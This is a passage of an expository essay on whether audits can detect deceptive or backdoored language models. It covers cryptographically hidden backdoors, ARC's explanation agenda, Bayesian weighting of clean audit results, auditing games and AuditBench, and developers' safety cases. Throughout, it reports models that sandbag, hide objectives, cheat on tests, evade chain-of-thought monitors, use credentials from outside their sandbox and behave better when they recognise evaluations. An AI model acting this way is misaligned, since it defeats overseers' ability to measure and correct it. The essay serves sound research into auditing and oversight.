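- If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, an efficient defender can protect the class against sufficiently rare triggers.
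- For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, defence takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.
- For circuits with few layers relative to their size, the answer is unknown.
- For all circuits of moderate size, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient program that rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which one a rewritten circuit came from.

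This guarantee doesn't directly hide a backdoor, because the original and backdoored functions differ on the trigger, so Christiano and colleagues combine it with another cryptographic tool to prove the impossibility result. The two circuits disagree on a single input. Even given that input and the full circuit, the defender can tell which circuit it has only negligibly better than by chance. Since circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, no efficient monitor can recognise every possible trigger from the finished network alone.

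### A defence that reads the mechanism

The defence for decision trees counts the tests the tree applies to an input before reaching an answer, and raises an alarm if there are too many. It doesn't train new models.

When inputs are uniformly random yes-or-no values, a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them reach any given end point at depth $k$. Suppose the trigger reaches an end point at depth $a$ in the original tree and depth $b$ in the backdoored tree. The trees disagree on every input that follows the same two paths, and these make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. If the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in $2^{60}$, then $a+b$ must be at least 60, so at least one of the depths must be 30 or more. In a tree with 1,000 end points, a random input reaches that depth less than about once in a million times, so the backdoored tree is almost certainly the one that goes so deep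 on the trigger. The defender can therefore flag every input that reaches depth 30.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it relies on how the function computes its answer. They think mechanistic defences are more likely to work against deception than defences that train new models, because the new models might learn to deceive for the same reasons as the original. But they have few examples, and a harmless-looking formula shows how the obvious generalisation can fail.

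For $n$ true-or-false variables, Thomas Read found a longer formula that differs from "$x_n$ and $x_{n-1}$" only on one trigger input, where the first $n-1$ variables are true and the last is false. A monitor that looks for gates receiving unusual combinations of values would miss the trigger, because every gate in Read's formula receives each possible combination on at least one in eight random inputs. But rewriting the formula exposes a part that is true on only one in $2^{n-1}$ random inputs. The formula uses no cryptography to hide this part, so a monitor that simplified the formula first might detect it.

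### Gradient descent is not an attacker

These impossibility results rule out an efficient inspector that works on every network, but they leave open whether one could work on networks produced by ordinary training. An attacker can choose the weights or the random numbers with a cryptographic scheme in mind, whereas gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the loss.

Whether a backdoor can be hidden also depends on how it enters the network. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples, which mark whether each input is a trigger. If ordinary training can learn the secret rule from these examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard for any efficient learner, the attacker can't install it by this method.

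Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models learned to apply this rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule multiplied the numbers by 16 secret weights, added the results and kept the remainder after division by 1,024. The models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly under this rule, but both they and the defenders did no better than chance on new lists.

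This is some evidence that ordinary training doesn't easily produce cryptographic secrets, but the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an auditor looking for an unknown deceptive mechanism has none. Even an auditor who knew the rule might be unable to produce a trigger, for example if the trigger were the factors of RSA-2048.

Training might also hide a mechanism without any cryptography. Christiano and colleagues think their construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training but find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense. Researchers already struggle to understand networks that nobody tried to disguise. The positive results also don't transfer straightforwardly to deceptive models, because the trigger in such a model depends on the model's reasoning and isn't a random draw from $D$.

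### Building the explanation during training

ARC's answer is to observe training as well as the finished network. Anyone with the secret key used to build the obfuscated circuit could easily recognise its trigger. ARC hopes that a record of training could similarly help an inspector recognise a deceptive model's trigger.

Such a record can add information when, for example, a training algorithm tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. According to ARC, someone who watches the search can report that these weights are unusual, but may have no short way to prove it from the weights themselves.

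ARC's "train and explain" conjecture makes the idea more precise. Let a training algorithm $T$ turn random numbers $s$ into weights $T(s)$. For every such $T$, there should be an explaining algorithm $E$ that turns the same random numbers into an explanation $E(s)$, with
$$\text{Time}(E)\le O(\text{Time}(T)).$$
Given $E(s)$, a mechanistic estimator should do at least as well as random sampling, as in the matching sampling principle, except that performance is now also averaged over $s$. The original principle requires only that a suitable explanation exists, whereas this version also requires that an algorithm can find it within a constant factor of the training time.

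If explaining a network takes as much computation as training it, the total computation doubles. ARC calls this an "alignment tax of 100%" and considers it well worth accepting to avoid catastrophe. However, the conjecture allows any constant factor, so an explanation that takes 50 times as much computation as training would also satisfy it.

ARC doesn't yet know what form such an explanation should take. One of its researchers illustrates one possibility with AlphaZero, a network that mastered board games without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm can reproduce all the weights if it is given the random numbers used in training. But running it takes as long as training did. A more useful explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last. The researcher describes this part of the agenda as half-baked.

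No one has yet worked through a non-trivial case. In 2025, ARC believed it could learn the explanation alongside training for its networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained final layer, but it had only partly worked out how to turn that explanation into an estimate. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors* had earlier named finding explanations as the natural candidate for the agenda's main technical risk, because there was no simple intuitive reason to think it was feasible.

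The former ARC researcher David Matolcsi argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that explaining anything interesting will require a way to decide how much of a limited explanation to devote to each part of the model's behaviour. He considers this "extremely hard" and says nobody knows how to do it. Dormant mechanisms make this harder, because a switch that almost never affects the training loss would look like a poor use of space. The method would need some other criterion for including it.

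### An auditor who sees only the final weights

An auditor who has only the finished weights can find flaws and, if the network is small enough, may be able to prove that it has none of a given kind. But no efficient method can do this for every network. ARC expects that tools a deceptive model can't evade will need to monitor the training process.

A record of training helps only if the auditor can trust it. Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that are hidden from observers who have the weights. The training record for such a model would show the agreed algorithm running on unaltered data, with numbers that look random. ARC's conjecture doesn't protect against these backdoors, because its guarantee is an average over truly random numbers and concerns average outputs, which the backdoor barely changes. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers,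 or that several independent servers could generate them together. The company would also have to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, which currently takes considerably more work than running it. These safeguards are harder to arrange when the customer also relies on the company to design the training procedure.

An explanation supplied by the developer raises the same question of trust. ARC doesn't require its estimator to check whether an explanation is true, because the conjecture assumes that the explaining algorithm ran during training. An outside auditor would need evidence that it did. ARC has considered requiring explanations that the estimator can verify, but this could multiply the estimator's running time by the length of the network's description. For a model with a billion weights, that would mean at least a billion times as much computation, which ARC doesn't expect to be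 feasible.

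## How much does it count when an audit finds no deception?

No efficient method can expose every hidden mechanism, so developers will often have to decide how much weight to give an audit that found nothing. A clean result is evidence that a model isn't deceptive only to the extent that the audit would have found deception if it had been there. Calculating the strength of that evidence is simple, but it requires two rates that researchers have barely begun to measure.

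### The likelihood rule

Let $d$ be an audit's detection rate, the probability that it raises an alarm if the model is deceptive. Let $f$ be its false alarm rate, the probability that it raises an alarm if the model is honest. After a clean result, the odds of deception are
$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$
This applies the law of likelihood, under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

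Suppose 10% of models like the one under audit are deceptive, and the audit flags 75% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are deceptive and 25 of those pass. Of the 900 honest models, 855 pass. A model that passes has a 25 in 880 chance of being deceptive, or about 2.8%. If the audit flags only 20% of deceptive models, 80 of them pass and the chance is about 8.6%. If it flags only 5% of them, the same rate as for honest models, the chance stays at 10% after a clean result.

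An alarm from a weak audit is much more informative than a clean result. If the audit catches 20% of deceptive models, an alarm raises the probability of deception from 10% to about 31%, while a clean result lowers it by less than two percentage points. This is one way to understand Nanda's view that interpretability is better suited to finding misalignment than to proving there is none.

The audit contributes only the ratio, which for 75% detection is about 0.26. Someone who started with a 1% probability of deception ends at about 0.3%, and someone who started at 50% ends at about 21%. They could agree about the quality of the audit and still disagree about whether to deploy the model.

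A fishing example that goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington shows how a clean result can be worthless. Someone hauls in a full net from a lake and finds that every fish is longer than ten inches. If small fish can swim through the mesh, the catch would look the same whether all the fish in the lake are large or only half of them are, so it is no evidence about whether the lake has small fish. A sparse autoencoder whose training data never included a trigger may likewise be unable to detect any feature that only the trigger activates, in which case not finding such a feature is no evidence that it is absent.

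The rule also requires auditors to use everything they saw, and a safety case that reports only "We found no deception" can omit relevant evidence. Suppose the auditors also noticed a feature that they couldn't interpret, which activated whenever the model discussed its overseers. They might reasonably decide that this isn't enough to raise an alarm. But if 30% of the deceptive models that pass the audit have such a feature, and only 10% of the honest ones that pass do, the chance of deception rises from 2.8% to about 8%.

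Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* objects to the view that missing evidence counts only when researchers would strongly expect to find it. Scientists who study ancient rocks often draw conclusions from missing evidence that they had little chance of finding. Brewer thinks this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. The likelihood rule is less strict than the view Brewer criticises, since it gives some weight to a clean result even when detection is unlikely. But Brewer's account fits early audits quite well, because a clean result from an untested tool can be a good reason to investigate what the tool would have missed, though not to deploy the model.

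### Second audits and selective reporting

If a second audit has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 6 of the 25 deceptive models that passed the first audit will also pass the second. The probability that a model is deceptive after passing both audits is then about 0.8%. If the second audit makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, all 25 pass again and the probability stays at 2.8%.

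Most pairs of audits will be somewhere in between, and a shared blind spot limits how far any number of audits can lower the probability of deception. Suppose no available tool can detect 1% of deceptive mechanisms. Even if auditors catch all the others and resolve every false alarm, one deceptive model in the original 1,000 will pass, as will the 900 honest ones, so the probability that a passing model is deceptive can't fall below about 0.1%.

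Selective reporting weakens the evidence too. Suppose a developer commissions three independent audits of the same model and publishes a single clean result if any audit produces one. A deceptive model has about a 58% chance of passing at least one audit, since it fails all three only 42% of the time. An honest model almost certainly passes at least one. A reader who knows about this policy should put the probability of deception at about 6%, while a reader who thinks there was only one audit will put it at 2.8%.

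### What auditing teams have found

The 75% in these examples happens to match the result of a well-known exercise. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, and four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded.

Even if the four teams were a random sample of auditors, three successes out of four would be compatible with any success rate from about 19% to 99%, at 95% confidence. At the low end, a clean audit would be almost worthless. All four teams also examined the same model, so the exercise measures how often different auditors find one particular flaw, not how often a given team would find others. It included no honest model, so it couldn't measure how often teams raise false alarms.

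The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran a harder exercise with partners that included honest models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which focused on models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. Sandbagging could lead developers to deploy a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless, and a blue team tried to identify the sandbaggers.

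In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception to the models' activations. It classified one model out of five correctly. It flagged one of the two sandbaggers, but judged the other fit to deploy and flagged all three harmless models.

Taken at face value, those results give a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 100%, so a clean verdict from this team would prove that a model was sandbagging. Five models are far too few to support that conclusion, but false alarms clearly affect how much a clean result counts. An audit that flags nearly every model can have a high detection rate and still provide little evidence about the few it clears.

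The probes did better than the other methods. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tasks, and the blue team would have made somewhat better predictions by relying on them more. But the probes also raised false alarms, and the team had trouble validating them and didn't know their error rates, so it didn't trust them enough.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer greatly improved the scores of the sandbagger the team had missed, so the team identified it. The team also cleared one harmless model. But it lowered its estimate of the probability that the sandbagger it had previously caught was sandbagging from 93% to 49%, and it still suspected the other two harmless models, so it was right about only two of the five. Later analysis suggested that the team would probably have caught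 both sandbaggers with enough time to apply the same training to every task. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (including five from an easier practice game) and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

The training was an imperfect way to detect the two sandbaggers because it sometimes improved harmless models too, but it did restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do could therefore apply it to every model without deciding which ones are sandbagging. This doesn't work for a model that waits for an unknown trigger, because the developer would have nothing to train it on.

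### A benchmark of 56 flawed models

AuditBench replaces human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the same audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One flatters every user, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers used two methods to plant the behaviours and two to train the models not to confess them.

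The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can chat with the target model and use one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of target and tool. These are some of the average success rates:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
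| A helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the target. The five that do raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of targets, but on average they made the agent slightly worse on the targets trained more thoroughly not to confess. One reason is that agents often failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never found the cheating. A safety case therefore needs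 the detection rate of the whole audit, including whoever interprets the tools' output.

Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. With chat alone, the agent found one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. It succeeded in 8 with the autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. But none of the internal tools helped it discover that another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent found this in 14 or 15 of 16 audits when it got the target to write the user's messages, because the target kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

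The averages hide such differences, which affect how much a second audit adds. With chat alone, the agent found one behaviour, withholding information that could harm animals, in 60 of 64 audits, but found another, agreeing with users who are wrong, in only 17. With Petri's results, it found the first in 37 and the second in 41. With the same tool, the agent tends to miss the same flaws each time, so running it twice adds less than the calculation for independent audits suggests, and switching to a different tool is more useful.

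The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of audits in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest. If these were detection rates, then with the earlier example's 10% prior and 5% false alarm rate, the probability of deception after a clean audit would be about 5.4% for the easiest group and 8.3% for the hardest.

However, they are not quite detection rates in that sense. Every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw, and the agent always makes ten guesses, so it never reports that a model is clean. To find out how much a clean report from this agent should count, researchers would need to add models without planted flaws and let the agent report that it found nothing.

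### Planted flaws and natural ones

A developer who audits a new model wants to know the detection rate for flaws that arise in ordinary training. These exercises measure the rate for planted flaws, which could be higher or lower.

Planted flaws may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its internal representations. A flaw that emerged gradually during general training might be more spread out. But a red team that is trying to win may produce flaws harder to find than accidental ones. The sandbagging models were trained directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could have caught them. Taylor and colleagues think that a model that did reason about its strategy could be easier to detect, or harder if it resisted the auditors' methods.

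Stronger agents should use the tools better than Haiku 4.5 did, but they will also be auditing models more capable than Llama 3.3. Testing more planted flaws of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty, just as more clean tests reduce the $3/n$ bound on a failure rate, but we still wouldn't know whether natural flaws are easier or harder to find than planted ones.

Incidents outside the audit provide a further check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (two versions of one model with different safeguards) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. If models that pass their audits later misbehave, developers should lower their estimate of the detection rate, which weakens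 every clean result from similar audits. But a deceptive mechanism that has not yet been triggered produces no incidents.

### When the model recognises the audit

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a deceptive model recognises an audit with probability $a$ and behaves well whenever it does. A behavioural audit that would otherwise detect deception at a rate of $d$ then detects it at a rate of $(1-a)d$. If $d$ is 75% and $a$ is 60%, the detection rate falls to 30%, and a clean result lowers the probability of deception from the original 10% to about 7.6% instead of 2.8%.

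Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had significant rates of this evaluation awareness, "and not always verbalized". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was in a test.

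Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't voice. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scores the investigator's findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, a reader can't tell how far to discount an audit that finds no deception.

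The effect can go in either direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six OpenAI models' behavior in a safety test with their behavior in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a model working on a long task respects the warnings it comes across. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's news report on the study, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real-use cases.

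The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input, presumably because they took the genuine warnings for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling models only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, while naming the right objective improved the results and naming a wrong one worsened them.

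Evaluation awareness can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed detections. This is only mildly reassuring about deceptive models, because the study's test cases matched real ones only approximately and its agents were ordinary ones that misunderstood what the testers wanted. A deceptive model that correctly guesses what the testers want has the information it needs to pass.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick experiment by an independent researcher, found something closer to the feared effect. It gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate changed little, from 57% to 53%. At those rates, Fable 5.2 would get through ten runs without cheating about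 48% of the time with the line, but less than 2% of the time without it. The author calls the work very tentative, and models in real audits are rarely told so plainly that they are being tested.

The evidence doesn't support attributing the good test results of recent models to this kind of awareness alone. Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment) for more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 is also the more suspicious of the two. But Opus 5.5 used outside files or credentials in only 3.3% of scenarios, even though its internal awareness score is almost the same as that of Mythos 5.1. The awareness scores come from different tests, so this comparison is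 rough, but it suggests that something besides suspicion made the newer models stay inside.

### Suppressing the suspicion

If researchers can find the activations that represent a model's suspicion, they can weaken them and see whether the model behaves worse. This is one of the clearest ways that access to internals could make a clean audit more convincing. It has already revealed misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ordinary tests had missed.

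Later results are less dramatic. When Anthropic inhibited such representations in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while other evaluations changed little. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the tests suggest, or it may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case the same suspicion would also protect against misuse in deployment. thezvi thinks it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right.

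*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no increase in self-preservation in either of two models after suppressing their awareness of being tested. If the models had been hiding self-preservation, suppression should have revealed more of it. But strengthening the awareness in one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, lowered its measured self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%, so awareness can make that model look safer. Words that signal awareness appeared at a rate of only 0.8% before it was strengthened and 5.2% after. Suppression may have made no difference because there was so little awareness to suppress.

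The likelihood rule applies to these experiments too. If a model behaves just as well after its suspicion of being tested is suppressed, that is evidence of honesty only if suppression would have exposed a model that was pretending. In Opus 4.6, according to thezvi, steering reduced the suspicion the model voiced but had less effect on its unvoiced suspicion. A deceptive model that still silently recognised the test would keep behaving well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* does cite an experiment in which altering activations made a model act more as it would in deployment. Researchers can measure how often suppression works by applying it to model organisms that misbehave only when they believe they are deployed. That rate would again come from planted flaws, and researchers would have to measure it separately for each method of suppression.

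## How strong a claim should a safety argument make?

A clean audit may lower the estimated probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 3%, but the developers still have to decide whether 3% is low enough to continue training the model or to release it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. Whether a risk is unacceptable depends on the possible harm and on the alternatives. Engineers faced a similar problem decades ago, when computers began to control passenger aircraft.

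### What testing couldn't show about aircraft software

A common target for flight-critical systems is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours of testing by the rule of three, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need 340 years. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing cannot feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software at this level.

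Redundancy gets around the problem only if engineers can show that the components fail independently. If three computers each fail once in a thousand hours, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can often defend the assumption of independence for physical faults, such as a worn-out chip. But copies of a program share its mistakes, and separate teams writing their own versions may make mistakes on the same difficult cases. To confirm that the versions fail independently, testers would have to measure how often they fail together, and those joint failures are as rare as the failure they want to rule out.

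Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$, and all values of $\lambda$ are initially equally likely, then after $T$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is
$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,Te^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda=\frac{T}{T+t}.$$
A system that has run for a year without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running another year without one.

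Knowledge of the design can improve these odds. In the simplest version of the calculation, it counts as $b$ extra hours of clean running, so $T+b$ replaces $T$. For the chance of failure in the next hour to be one in a billion, $T+b$ must be about a billion. If testers manage 10,000 hours, knowledge of the design has to account for the other 99.999%. Littlewood and Strigini considered evidence such as good engineering practice and models of how a system's parts combine. They concluded that adding this evidence to tests raises the reliability anyone can demonstrate, but not nearly to this level. Regulators certified aircraft software anyway, largely on evidence of a disciplined development process.

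### Where the comparison breaks down

The number of tests is less of an obstacle for language models, which can answer billions of queries in a few days. The problem is that the calculation assumes a constant failure rate. Physics limits what an aircraft's sensors can report, but people can type anything into a language model, and some of them are trying to make it fail. A deceptive model might never fail until its trigger appears.

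Neural networks also lack most of the design evidence that makes up $b$. An engineer can usually trace each part of a flight control program to a requirement. Nobody specifies what a network's weights compute, so an interpretability explanation has to recover the design afterwards. These explanations are a poor substitute so far because they leave part of the computation unexplained. An engineer who leaves a module out of an analysis knows that it exists and which other modules it can affect, but researchers lack this knowledge about the part of a network they haven't explained.

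The warning about redundancy does carry over, since a probe, a monitor and a sandbox may all fail against the same attempt at sabotage.

### Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* became the first detailed attempt by a leading developer to argue that a deployed model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through its own misbehaviour. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk of such sabotage from Claude Opus 4 at "very low, but not completely negligible", based on the model's capabilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it. They call the document a risk report because they were estimating the existing risk, not arguing that it met a limit set in advance.

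Anthropic had planned to make three largely independent arguments, as in its earlier hypothetical sketches: the model couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan, wouldn't try, and would be caught if it did. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains why this didn't quite work. Current models can already do a fair amount of harm if they aren't monitored. Bowman is fairly convinced that they have no hidden malign intentions, but he can't rule out that an unusual context will occasionally push a model out of its normal persona. And no leading developer yet has all the infrastructure needed to make a compelling argument that a model would be caught.

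The team instead described nine pathways to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or stealing the model's own weights. For each one, they argued that the risk was low by combining smaller claims from a set of a few dozen. Much of the work was finding out who at the company would notice a strange action and how quickly they would respond. A problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking turned out to matter for two or three pathways. Bowman also says the exercise showed where an interpretability method Anthropic hadn't prioritised could make the case much stronger.

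METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained additional non-public evidence for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR and an internal review team accepted the risk estimate but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

According to the newsletter Savvymonk, Anthropic's February 2026 safety evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 included interpretability investigations, simulated scenarios and monitoring of real use. Anthropic found no sign of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". But the company warned that backdoors planted through data poisoning would be "especially difficult to catch", NDTV reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

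Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* treats pervasive misalignment separately from context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic considers unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. If this conclusion is wrong, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims that the expected harm is low and that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe, but not that such misalignment is very unlikely.

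This division fits what detectors can currently do. In Anthropic's model organisms, a hidden goal of pleasing judges showed up in the activations even on unrelated prompts, but a tendency to cheat on coding tasks did not. Looking inside a model is therefore more likely to reveal a goal that is always active than one that is active only in particular contexts. None of the August report's eight main claims is directly about the model's internals, so an explanation can only support them indirectly, for example through the alignment assessment. Anthropic also says it might be wrong in two ways that would affect much of this evidence. Models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

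Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions didn't change. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

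METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about models that automate AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns a February report, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. No explanation of the network would have filled that gap, because the mistake was in the account of how harm could occur. METR had much more access to internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

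### OpenAI's safeguards and safety cases

OpenAI's public arguments depend mainly on behavioural tests, containment and monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. But Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to.

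Flags can become rarer because a model behaves better or because the monitor misses more. If Astra misbehaved as often as its predecessor but the monitor caught only half as much, the number of flags would halve. Missed misbehavior probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since Astra also respected its limits better in other tests, and the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it was instructed to evade. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go "beyond examining the model's chain of thought". Detectors that read activations are an obvious candidate.

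Ordinary use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not captured and that appeared when staff used a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and later restored limited access. Learning about failures through use is acceptable only if people can recover from the first one.

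In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. None of the proposed measures listed in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* requires an explanation of the network. They include tracking whether models recognise tests, setting thresholds that block further progress, and automatically pausing a run when a monitor detects serious misbehaviour.

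By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases. It says that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes outside assessments that will complement these safety cases. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, will assess four claims:

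- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't make the model attempt subversion.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The second and third claims are about tests and service records, which have the limits that Littlewood and Strigini described. The first is closest to an argument from design. Assessors can examine what training rewarded without producing a trigger. But training can produce goals that nobody meant to reward, so even a sound reward scheme doesn't establish what the network learned.

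### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case but not most of the method behind it. They work in safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases for industries such as nuclear power. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. AI safety cases are mostly arguments, made once a model is finished, that its developers looked for problems and didn't find them.

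In safety-critical industries, developers identify hazards from the start, eliminate those they can, and reduce the remaining risks. They record who accepts whatever risk is left and keep the safety argument up to date until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues also find faults in AI safety arguments themselves. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The success of safety cases in safety-critical industries is a reason to use them for AI only if AI developers adopt those industries' methods.

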